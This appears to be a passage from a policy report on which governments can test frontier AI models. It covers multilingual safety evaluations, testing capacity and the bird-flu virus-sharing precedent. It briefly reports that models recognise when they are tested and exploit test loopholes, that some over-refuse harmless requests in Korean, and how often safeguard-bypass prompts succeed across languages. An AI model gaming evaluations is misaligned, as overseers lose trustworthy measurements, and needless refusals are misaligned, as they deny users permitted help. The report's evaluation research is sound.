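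Keeping a model from most countries also leaves their software unchecked while others fix theirs. This harm is reduced because much of the world runs the same operating systems and browsers. When Microsoft fixes a flaw that Mythos found, a bank in Lagos can install the update. The bank has to do so quickly, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out where the flaw was.

But US technology companies won't repair a Nigerian bank's own code or a Kenyan ministry's tax portal. These systems stay as weak as they were, and attackers will eventually get a model as capable as Mythos, either by stealing one or because another company releases one. The first organisations to receive Mythos Preview got access about two months before the partners added in June, and about seven months before India's cyber agency.

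This is a good argument for early defensive access, which carries much of the same risk of misuse as testing, but a poor one for evaluator access, because evaluating a model in Nairobi would not repair any servers there. Results access would help more. The American scheme of June 2026 asks developers to submit models for testing 30 days before general release. A foreign government could in principle have weeks of warning that a model able to take over weakly defended networks was about to go on sale, and could use that time to take its oldest systems offline. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a warning that left out the prompts and the names of the flaws.

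## Whether more governments could test, and what they would find

Most of the excluded governments could test released models with a small team and rented computing power, though few could soon match the British institute's work on unreleased ones. They would mostly find cases where the models fail in their own languages and institutions, and would be less likely to discover a new dangerous capability, because one competent laboratory can usually measure such capabilities for everyone.

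### What a testing body needs

A small institute needs people who can design a test, read the answers in the relevant language and recognise a misleading result. It also needs enough computing power to run or query the models. To test an unreleased model, it also needs premises secure enough for the developer to trust and contacts at the company who will answer questions during the test, both of which take time to acquire.

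Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average safety institute's budget at $10 million and its staff at a few dozen people. Resources must vary widely, since the British institute regularly tests unreleased models, while Kenya joined the Network without having announced an institute.

India and Brazil could afford an institute of average size, which has a budget of $10 million. That is less than 1% of the budget of India's national AI mission, which is about $1.25 billion. Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% of that, or at most $21 million, for oversight and governance. That would fund an average institute for about two years at most, if the $10 million is an annual figure. Both governments have chosen to spend their AI money mainly on other things.

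Testing a frontier model takes much less computing power than building one, because the tester runs the model without training it. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to dangerous requests in English and Korean. The American company Scale AI and South Korea's safety institute ran the study together. The researchers used ten of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, through paid online services. They ran the other four, all Korean, on their own machines, using two to eight advanced Nvidia chips for each model.

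Many African researchers could not afford even that. A Brookings essay on open models in Africa cites a study of data scientists who use Zindi, an African online platform. Only 1% had a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs most AI models, on their premises. Another 4% paid for cloud access, and most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month, enough for two hours a day on an older chip. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or free tools with usage limits. One of those older chips cost 75% of GDP per person in Kenya and 22% in South Africa.

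Those figures describe what individuals can pay, so they are a poor guide to what a government could buy. Kenya's treasury could pay for eight chips, but keeping them running would be harder, because countries in Sub-Saharan Africa average 87 power cuts a year. Hiring engineers to use them would be harder still.

### Whether a lack of capacity explains exclusion

A government's technical capacity does not reliably predict its access. Japan, Canada and Australia all have safety institutes, but there is no public record of any of them having evaluator access. Kenya received a seat in the Network despite having little capacity. A developer might be more willing to share a model with a government that has a good laboratory, but that has not been enough for those three US allies.

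Lack of capacity may also be partly a result of exclusion, because institutes learn to test models by doing it. In the Network's first joint exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's institute first scored the model at 89.9%, while the American institute scored it at 96.4%. When they compared code and records, they found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text for reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, but an institute working alone might have published the wrong figure.

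Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that countries develop the capacity to check AI systems when someone pays for the work. They cite a 2024 British government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance (checking AI systems), with more than 12,500 employees. By contrast, they found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. Eticas, the foundation that published their paper, carries out such audits and would benefit if funders required more of them. Their explanation is still plausible, because engineers have little reason to specialise in audits in a country where nobody pays for them.

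Testers need access as well as money. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link records about its residents, but could not get access. Governments that want to examine American models may be unwilling to open their own systems to outsiders.

India is the hardest case to explain by a lack of money. Its government announced a safety institute in January 2025, but the institute has no established public record of testing frontier models. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) that AI safety in India and the Global South was closely tied to "institutional readiness". He also asked for fair access to computing power and data, but not for access to unreleased models.

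A new institute would also find testing harder than Britain's did in 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### The Network's three joint tests

The Network ran three joint tests between October 2024 and July 2025, and Kenya took part in the second and third. All three were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so the results are only rough evidence about the models.

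| Test | Models | Languages | Members named as taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in the language test | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore, with input from others |
| Second, results in February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom; the United States helped analyse the cyber results |
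| Third, results in July 2025 | Two unnamed models: one closed, one open-weight | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu | The same nine, without the United States |

The first test measured ability, not safeguards. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), Llama did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. The American institute ran this part alone and gave the model its worked examples in English, which may have widened the gap.

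The second test examined whether safeguards worked in different languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that the members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The full English set had 699 prompts. Human reviewers judged an average of 14.9% of one model's answers unacceptable, and 26.3% of the other's. Results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones, and usually worse.

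The amount of text available in each language did not fully explain the differences. On attempts to bypass safeguards, at least one model failed about half the time in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of online text, as well as in Swahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages. The two models' results also differed from each other, by up to 31 percentage points within a single category in Swahili.

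Native speakers were most useful for checking the automated grader, a third AI model that judged the answers. The grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often mistakenly accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though harmful information followed. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' earlier summary of the exercise, also reports that human reviewers found discrepancies in the automated results, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. Without those reviewers, the Network would have published less reliable failure rates.

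Speaking the language was not always enough to test a model well. One Telugu prompt, taken from a Japanese set of questions, asked about the parentage of someone whose father might live in Yokohama. The model's answer included a jumbled passage about the film industry and drifted into English. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some of the prompts invalid. Reviewers in Hong Kong might have judged the same answers differently.

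The second exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which Britain led. The institutes gave Mistral Large 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, ten times each, to see whether the language affected its ability. They also ran 13,000 prompts from a French test ten times each. The summary gives lessons about method but no scores.

In the third exercise, the models acted as agents that could use simulated software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, based on 156 tasks per language. The closed model failed about 54% of the time on average and the open-weight model about 77%. These rates overstate the danger because refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure, as did being unable to complete one. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such a failure.

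Safety followed no consistent pattern across languages. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the closed model. The institutes ran each test once, and a difference of two percentage points on 156 tasks is about three answers, so they could have missed even a real gap of several points.

Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to this exercise, including phishing and impersonation. Stephanie Kasaon, a named contributor to both the second and third exercises, was also one of the African researchers behind the 2025 white paper, which lists her affiliation as AI Action Lab. This suggests that a government with few testers of its own can draw on people outside the civil service.

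Larger institutes did more of the technical work. Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks, while France and South Korea ran their own variations. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercises suggest that small institutes can contribute, but they do not show that a small institute could run a frontier test alone.

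### Safeguards in other languages since 2023

The best-known evidence that safeguards fail in less-resourced languages is now old. In 2023, researchers found a 79% failure rate for GPT-4 in these languages, according to *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025). The rate for the same requests in English was below 1%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). A study published in 2024 found that models were still about three times as likely to produce harmful content in less-resourced languages as in well-resourced ones.

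Newer results are better for the leading closed models, at least in Korean. Lee and colleagues gave 14 models 1,235 dangerous tasks in English and Korean. Korean has plenty of online text, so the results are weak evidence about languages with less, such as Hausa or Telugu.

Most models gave less harmful answers in Korean, although the researchers had expected Korean settings to weaken the models' safeguards. On average, the models complied with 9.6% of direct requests for something dangerous. The closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while the open-weight models from the United States, China and France complied 6 points more often.

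Some models were more cautious in Korean, refusing harmless requests up to about twice as often as in English, which made them less useful to Korean users. A tester who looked only for dangerous answers would have called those models safer and missed the unnecessary refusals.

Small open-weight models remain a concern in African languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined what happens inside such models when they receive harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, the researchers subtracted a model's average internal state on safe prompts from its average on harmful ones. The result, *r*, is a list of numbers that describes how the model's state shifts when a request is harmful. They then calculated how much of the English shift appeared in the other language:

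retained share = (*r*(English) · *r*(other language)) ÷ (*r*(English) · *r*(English)) × 100%

A share of 100% means the other language produces the full shift seen in English, and 0% means it produces none. The share was below 10% in nearly every case. In Hausa it ranged from about −4% to 1%. The main exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 28%, but the share for Swahili in a Mistral model was about −8%.

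These percentages are not failure rates, because a model could recognise danger in Hausa differently from English, or understand the prompt too poorly to give a useful answer. The models also had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models, so the results are a reason to test larger models in these languages, not evidence that those models are unsafe. The results matter in practice because small models are the ones people can run on cheap equipment.

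Separate safety filters may help. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, one recent filter covers 17 languages and another 119. But much of their training data was machine-translated from English, so they may miss a threat that a native speaker would phrase differently.

### What one laboratory can find for everyone

If a model can take over a poorly defended company network in a London test, it can probably do the same to a similar network in Lagos. If Nigeria receives the London result, it can learn that the model is dangerous without repeating the test.

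A second laboratory can still catch the first one's mistakes. In the Network's first exercise, Llama scored almost ten percentage points higher on a reading test when the American institute ran it than when the British institute did, because the American institute put more work into its instructions to the model. A lone tester that made too little effort could underestimate a dangerous ability by a similar margin. But each additional laboratory is likely to add less than the one before.

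Each additional laboratory adds less to the chance of finding a particular flaw. If each has an independent chance *p* of finding it, then after *k* laboratories have looked, the next one raises the chance that somebody finds it by *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 50%, the second laboratory adds 25 percentage points and the fifth adds about three. The real gain is probably smaller, because laboratories often use the same benchmarks and would miss the same flaws.

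The result is different for a flaw that appears only in Hausa. If none of the first four laboratories has a Hausa speaker, they have almost no chance of finding it, and a fifth laboratory with one would add nearly the full 50 points. Expanding from five testers to ten would therefore help most if the new testers brought languages and expertise that the first five lacked.

The Hausa speaker does not have to work for the Nigerian government, though. The Network tested Telugu and Hindi without India's participation, and the British institute could also hire speakers of other languages. This weakens the claim that only foreign governments can supply what the current testers lack.

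Testing requires local knowledge as well as people who speak the language. In the Korean study, experts replaced American institutions and places in the prompts with comparable Korean ones, which required knowing which Korean institutions were comparable. All 14 models then gave less harmful answers, even when the prompts stayed in English, so translating the prompts but keeping the American setting would have missed part of the effect. Testing for harms that depend on a country's hospitals or welfare offices also requires local records.

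### How much governments can learn without permission

Much of this evidence came from models that anyone could download or pay to use. The Korean study shows how much a safety institute can learn from such models. In three audits that required no evaluator access, academics in India found that commercial face and speech recognition services worked markedly worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western test data.

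A government that queries a released model as a customer can test it only with the developer's safeguards in place, so it cannot tell what the model would do without them. It also finds problems only after the public has begun using the model. Fixing a mistranslated medicine label a week after release is still worthwhile, but a week may be too long if the model helps someone make a pathogen.

Open-weight models remove the first limit, since testers can run them on their own machines and turn safeguards off. But they are poor substitutes for closed models in tests of safeguards. In the Korean study, changing the language shifted the results for the two kinds of model in opposite directions, so a government that tested only open-weight models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about closed ones.

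Governments also depend on developers to keep publishing weights. The Brookings essay points out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral retreated from earlier commitments to openness. In the essay, Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, says developers were sometimes sceptical when he asked for access.

The delay before an open-weight model matches the leading models matters more in cyber defence than in most other testing. India's cyber agency waited about seven months for Mythos after the first companies received it. An equally capable open-weight model released within that time would have helped the agency sooner, but attackers could have downloaded it on the same day, so India would have had no head start.

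The harm from relying on a weaker model also depends on which flaws it misses. The substitute models in CERT-In's sandbox might find most of the flaws in a payment system but miss the most dangerous one, and a general score for how far open-weight models trail frontier models would not show this.

A government could measure the delay by running each new open-weight model on a public set of hacking tasks, such as the 40 that the Network used, and comparing the scores with those of the leading closed models. The number of months an open-weight model takes to catch up would be a rough guide to how long the country's defenders must wait for comparable models if they rely on open weights alone.

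## What leverage excluded governments have: the virus-sharing precedent

Governments that want to test unreleased models depend on the consent of American companies. Indonesia once depended similarly on foreign companies for bird flu vaccines. It withheld virus samples that rich countries needed, and developing countries eventually got better terms. The tactic worked because nobody could get Indonesia's viruses anywhere else. India, Kenya and Brazil have several things that AI developers want, but most of them are replaceable.

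### Why Indonesia stopped sending samples

For about 50 years, governments had shared flu viruses with laboratories that worked with the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007), the laboratories analysed the samples, a WHO committee chose the strains most likely to spread, and companies made vaccines against them. The companies produced 250 to 300 million doses a year, mostly for people in rich countries. A WHO official called this a "north-north process" in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (2007).

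The imbalance mattered more once H5N1, a strain of bird flu, began to infect people. It killed up to 70% of the people known to have caught it, and scientists feared it would mutate and spread easily between humans. By September 2007 the virus had reached 60 countries, but most human cases since January 2006 had been in Indonesia. Scientists could not use samples from elsewhere to track how the Indonesian strains were changing.

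An Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that this prompted Indonesia to stop sending samples at the end of 2006, though other accounts date the halt to 2007. Indonesia objected that companies got the viruses free and sold the resulting vaccines at prices it could not afford. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them.

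Most developing countries supported Indonesia, according to *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). Western governments worried about giving in to "viral blackmail", as *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* puts it. The same article suggests that Indonesia's health minister was partly trying to impress voters at home by standing up to powerful foreigners.

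Both sides appealed to international law. Indonesia relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives countries control over genetic resources in their territory. Fidler thinks the convention was a poor fit, because it protects plants and animals that a country has looked after, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. The United States replied that international health regulations that took effect in June 2007 required countries to share samples without preconditions. But the regulations refer to "public health information" and do not expressly require countries to share samples. Fidler concludes that these arguments may have mattered less than the fact that Indonesia had the samples.

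Indonesia continued to withhold its samples even after the United States and Japan agreed in March 2007 to give $18 million to six developing countries, including Indonesia, India and Brazil, to help them make vaccines. In May the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, asked WHO's director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile and to work out new terms for sharing viruses. In September Indonesia sent samples from two fatal cases in Bali but did not give up its demands.

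*Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* credits Indonesia's refusal with forcing WHO's members to negotiate. They had still not agreed when another flu virus, H1N1, spread around the world in 2009. The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework on 24 May 2011, more than four years after Indonesia stopped sharing samples.

### What the 2011 Framework traded

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) ties virus samples to benefits through two standard contracts. The first covers transfers between laboratories in WHO's flu network. The second is between WHO and anyone outside the network who receives a sample, such as a vaccine company.

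Under the second contract, a company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, or reserve at least 10% for WHO to buy at affordable prices. WHO can negotiate the percentage between 5 and 20%. The company can also donate or reserve antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on one of two sets of terms.

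The Framework also asks companies that use the network to pay half its running costs. Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, so the companies' half was about $28 million a year. WHO's undated explainer, *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, gives the same figure as the current amount. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports that each company's payment depends on its seasonal flu vaccine sales and that most manufacturers pay, although they do not have to.

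Supplying countries gained information and influence as well. The laboratories must send them a summary of what they find, and WHO must share its assessments of pandemic risk with every member. Three experts from each of WHO's six regions sit on a group that monitors the Framework. The equivalent in AI testing would be access to results and some say in oversight. But Indonesia mainly demanded vaccines to protect its own people, which is closer to India's request to use Mythos for defence than to a request to test an unreleased model.

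### What it has delivered

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the Framework has raised $350 million from companies, supported 86 countries and secured more than 100 signed contracts. At the Framework's rate of $28 million a year, full payment from 2012 through 2025 would have been $392 million, so companies appear to have paid about nine-tenths of that amount.

However, $350 million over 14 years and 86 countries is less than $300,000 per country per year, and WHO spent some of it on global and regional work. Huvos (2026) acknowledges in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* that the funds are limited and only supplement other sources. The funds can still help. The head of Egypt's drug authority credits WHO's support through the Framework with helping Egypt become the first African country to reach an advanced WHO grade for regulating both vaccines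 and medicines.

The vaccines are still only promised, under contracts that secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits. Developing countries have most of the world's people, so 11% would leave many people there waiting. Hampton (2023), in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, doubts that the Framework will work as intended, because WHO has struggled to get large enough commitments from companies and no flu pandemic has tested the contracts. A government with a vaccine factory on its territory might also try to keep the doses at home.

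### The Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

The Framework covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, so it did not apply to COVID-19. After that pandemic, WHO's members negotiated a broader treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. Jon (2025), in *Pathogen sharing in the digital age*, explains that Article 12 was meant to correct a pattern from the pandemic, in which countries in the Global South often detected pathogens and rich countries hoarded the vaccines. Under the article, countries would promptly share pathogens and their genetic sequences, and manufacturers would share the resulting products.

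Article 12 sets a target of giving WHO access to 20% of production during a pandemic emergency, nearly twice the share of flu vaccine that WHO has secured. Article 12 also provides for binding contracts with participating manufacturers (Shao 2026, *Beyond frictionless access*). Negotiators left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Countries cannot sign and ratify the Agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

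Negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026, and got more time. Their ninth meeting ended in mid-November without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they aimed to finish it for the Assembly of May 2027. In December 2026 the 20% was therefore a target in a treaty that no country could yet ratify.

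The negotiators disagree even about which pathogens the annex should cover. The draft they considered in September included any pathogen that could spread persistently among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a note in the draft that left open whether to add a list of pathogens and whether to exclude flu. The official report of the meeting includes a request for WHO to provide papers on a network of laboratories and on which sequence databases it might recognise. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group close to developing countries, but the draft and the report are WHO documents.

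A larger dispute is about who has to sign a contract. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, which mostly gives the developing countries' side, rich countries want people to be able to use genetic sequences anonymously. WHO would not know which companies had used a sequence, so it could not ask them for vaccines. The argument for open access is speed. Hampton points out that researchers began work on COVID-19 vaccines from published sequences before they had physical samples. Shao proposes a compromise in which public health laboratories and non-commercial scientists keep quick access, and obligations begin once someone starts developing a product.

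The 2011 contracts cover physical material, and *Navigating the policy landscape* notes that this does not include genetic sequence data. As sequences replace samples, a country that withholds a virus loses bargaining power as soon as anyone publishes the virus's genome. Flu companies that have already signed would remain bound even if they worked only from sequences, but a new company might never need to sign.

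### Why a replaceable asset gives little leverage

A country's bargaining power over a virus can disappear quickly when the virus spreads abroad. During the 2016 Zika outbreak, Brazil's laws on genetic resources slowed foreign researchers' access to samples. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, the talks over terms became redundant when the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it easily.

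Indonesia's bargaining position was better in several ways than that of governments excluded from AI testing. Its government controlled the samples, other countries needed them urgently, and no other country had the same strains. The virus also kept changing, so last year's samples could not replace this year's. Withholding samples had a downside for Indonesia, since laboratories abroad used them to improve diagnostic tests, but that downside was uncertain and the government could tolerate it for months.

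None of the assets that excluded governments might use in AI has all these advantages.

| Asset | Who holds it | How easily developers could replace it | What withholding it would cost the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Governments, through their laws | With difficulty for a market as large as India's, easily for most small ones | Its firms and residents would lose useful tools |
| User data | Mostly the developers themselves; governments hold health and other public records | Easily for common languages, with difficulty for local records | Models would work less well for its people |
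| Annotation labour | Workers and the contractors who hire them | Easily, by hiring in another country | Workers would lose their wages at once |
| Minerals | Governments of countries with deposits | Slowly, because new mines take years | Export income |
| Data-centre sites | Governments and landowners | Easily before construction, with difficulty afterwards | Investment and nearby computing power |
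| Incident reports | Developers, for their own agents; governments, for many local scams and failures | Partly, through journalists and researchers | Developers would repair faults more slowly |
| Local-language expertise | Speakers at home and abroad | Easily for Hindi, with more difficulty for small languages | Safeguards would be weaker for its own people |

### Markets and minerals

Market access is the asset governments can control most directly. India could pass a law like the European Union's that lets officials examine models, though it would mostly apply to models already on sale in India.

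India can also matter less to a developer than its number of users suggests. Suppose a tenth of a company's users were Indian, and each brought in a fifth as much revenue as a user elsewhere. India would provide only about 2% of the company's revenue. A company that expected Indian incomes to rise might still make large concessions to stay, but one short of cash might leave.

A threat by India to ban American models would also be hard to believe, because its government spent months asking for one of them. A ban would take a defensive tool away from India's banks while attackers abroad kept theirs. A narrower threat, such as refusing government contracts for models that Indian officials had not tested, would be more credible because carrying it out would hurt India less.

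Minerals come closer to the leverage Indonesia had, because a company cannot move a deposit to another country. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and Brazil has large deposits of rare earths. But China refines most of both, so a country that only mines them controls one stage of production. Anthropic and OpenAI also don't buy ore, so a mineral producer would have to bargain with the US government and hope that it then pressed the developers.

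That route is indirect, but it might work. The United States set up Pax Silica partly to secure mineral supplies, and developers listened in September 2026 when the White House said who should test their models. However, joining Pax Silica brought India no public role in testing.

### Data, labour and sites

Governments control less of the other assets than people sometimes suggest. Indians' chatbot conversations go to the developer, so the Indian government cannot withhold them. It could withhold hospital records or other public-sector data, but, as with a virus sequence, it would lose most of its leverage once it handed over a copy.

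People who label data for AI companies usually work for contractors. If Kenya set conditions that a company disliked, the contractor could send the work to the Philippines, and Kenyan workers would lose their income long before the company noticed any harm. Kenya may have good reasons to regulate this work, such as raising pay, but regulation would be a poor way to get access to a model.

A host country has more leverage over a data centre's owner after construction, because the owner can move the chips but not the building or its power lines. Using that leverage might scare off the next investor. It also would not protect the host from a cut-off, because, as the Atlantic Council points out, American export controls usually apply to the company and its technology wherever the server is. Wealthy Gulf states with cheap energy have more to offer than Kenya, where an unreliable power supply makes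 a large data centre harder to run.

Incident reports are useful to developers, but developers already have them in the most serious cases, such as the intrusions in India. CERT-In could offer information the developers lack, such as records of how criminals use the developers' models against Indian victims, in exchange for test results.

Offering language expertise also works better than threatening to withhold it, because a developer can hire speakers of most large languages elsewhere. A Kenyan hospital that could show which translation errors harmed patients would be harder to replace.

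A government can strengthen its bargaining position by depending less on the other side. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* finds that laws on benefit sharing do not by themselves secure a fair share. Brazil has a stronger bargaining position partly because it has invested in its own health system and drug production. Similarly, a country that could run and test open-weight models well could refuse bad terms with less harm to itself, and a developer would have more to gain from letting the country's experts test an unreleased model.

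### Abdillahi's case for joint African negotiation

Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, argued in July 2026 that African governments should bargain over frontier AI as a bloc. She was responding to the June directive that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. African governments had no part in the dispute and learned about it from the news.

Abdillahi considers three other responses, each with a drawback. Governments could make developers host models locally, but this might keep useful health and farming products out of Africa. They could buy from China, which would replace one foreign dependence with another. They could build their own AI capacity, but that might take five to ten years. Joint negotiation could start sooner, through the African Union or the African Continental Free Trade Area. She concedes that these institutions may move slowly.

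Her main argument against separate deals is that each country negotiates from weakness and accepts poor terms. This is most convincing where a company could substitute one African country for another. If Kenya set rules for data labelling, a contractor could avoid them by moving to Uganda, unless Uganda had the same rules. A joint position on Swahili data would similarly stop a developer from playing Kenya off against Tanzania. Brazil and Puerto Rico had no such agreement on sharing Zika virus.

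African governments gain much less from acting together when developers can find a substitute outside Africa. The African Union's 55 members could not stop a company from moving labelling work to Asia or hiring Swahili speakers in London. Abdillahi herself writes that African institutions have almost no AI infrastructure to bargain with. A combined market would be worth more to developers than any single one, but a country could still abandon the common position if the US government or a developer offered it a better separate deal.

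The European Union, her model, has a rich market and can enforce its own laws, which the African Union mostly cannot. It still lost access to Mythos in June 2026, within days of Anthropic's offer. An African bloc with less power probably could not prevent a cut-off either, although it might get earlier notice or a place in talks about restoring access.

Abdillahi mainly wants a place in those talks, and this demand concerns the use of models rather than testing. She calls joint negotiation urgent on the grounds that decisions about restoring access were under way, but the United States had already lifted the suspension on 1 July. Her argument works better as advice to prepare for the next suspension. If African governments agreed on a common position, they could add a request for test results or a role in testing. South Africa and Kenya came close to making such a request in the September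 statement.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Abdillahi's historical case is the American export restrictions on encryption, which makes data unreadable without a key. Web browsers for export typically used 40-bit keys, while the American versions used 128-bit keys. Computers of the time could try all of the about 1.1 trillion possible values of a 40-bit key, but a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many, far too many to try.

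In Abdillahi's account, open-source software, European pressure and commercial demand ended the controls, and the EU won relief for its members first. She concludes that Africa should now act as a bloc too.

Her own account supports building alternatives as much as bargaining together. Programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption from published mathematics and run it on an ordinary computer, so American companies lost sales to products the controls could not restrict. Training a frontier model takes far more money and hardware, although Chinese open-weight models already put some pressure on American restrictions.

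The end of the controls also gave foreigners a better product but no say in what was safe to export. The case is therefore a useful precedent for India's request to use Mythos, but it is little help to a government that wants to test a model before release.

### Where a virus differs from a model

In the virus dispute, Indonesia had the virus that laboratories abroad wanted to examine. Today an American AI developer is in something like Indonesia's position, because it has the model that governments abroad want to examine. India and Kenya therefore have to find something else to trade.

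The reversal does give excluded governments an argument. In 2007 the American delegation told the World Health Assembly that every country had a duty to share virus samples promptly and without preconditions, because withholding them threatened everyone. An Indian diplomat could argue that the same duty applies to sharing a model that might help someone make a pathogen. The United States could answer that a leaked model would be dangerous too. The 2011 Framework addressed a similar worry about viruses by requiring anyone who received a candidate vaccine virus, in any country, to follow biosafety guidelines. But a laboratory can follow those guidelines and still be too insecure to hold a model's weights.

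The two cases also differ in timing. Indonesia waited more than four years for the Framework, and bird flu was still a threat when the Framework was adopted. The AI model that starts a dispute may be out of date within months, so an agreement that took four years would have to cover all future models.

Indonesia's tactic was also dangerous. Without its samples, scientists were less able to tell whether H5N1 was evolving to spread between people. Garrett and Fidler feared that other governments might take the dispute to the UN Security Council. No H5N1 pandemic followed, but Indonesia could not have known that none would when it stopped sharing, and an outbreak that began there would have hit Indonesians first.

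Governments could withhold most of the assets they might use as leverage over AI developers without putting other countries at risk. If India refused to buy a model, the refusal would mainly hurt Indians and the developer. Keeping a known danger secret would be closer to what Indonesia did. If Kenyan testers found a way to get weapons instructions from a model in Swahili, and the government withheld the finding to bargain for access, anyone who discovered the same method could keep using it.

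## Arrangements that could widen participation

Excluded governments have few assets that developers cannot replace, so they are most likely to get arrangements that require little of developers. Two such arrangements came out of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Trusted AI Commons is a shared collection of testing tools, and the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is an alliance of research groups. Neither provides access to unreleased models. Seven other designs could go further. They differ in who handles the model, who sees the results, who pays and who can refuse.

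### The Trusted AI Commons

The Commons covers benchmarks, red-teaming methods and audit tools. Its designers intended it mainly for poorer countries. A ministry in Nigeria or Tanzania, for example, could use a shared benchmark to check whether a system treats people unfairly before buying it. According to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Indian policy institute CPPR, India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers supply the tools.

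India seems to have first planned the collection under another name. In December 2025 the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) described an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South". The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi does not use the word "safety". Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted 15 references to AI safety in the 2023 Bletchley declaration and none in the New Delhi declaration.

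CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF endorsed the Commons, including Brazil, Nigeria, Britain, France and Japan, but not the United States. Organiser's *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) reports that 22 countries endorsed a separate guidance note on AI governance. The declaration mentions the two together, so the same countries may have endorsed both, but the number that endorsed the Commons is uncertain. The endorsers took on no obligations, since the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs published calls the Commons "voluntary and non-binding".

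Funding is the weak point. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety* reports that Abhishek Singh, the head of India's AI mission, said before the summit that India would propose a common fund for its shared collections. There is no public evidence that anyone set up the fund. The OECD, Mozilla, the British institute and others have given some practical help by inviting researchers worldwide to submit open-source testing tools by 31 March 2026, partly to supply the Commons.

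In *What India’s Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us*, Basu (2026) doubts that such collections achieve much. India had already promoted one for digital public services and another for cybersecurity, with modest results so far. Basu thinks these projects let India appear to lead the Global South without taking a position that might offend a partner, and notes that listing a good practice does not provide the money to carry it out.

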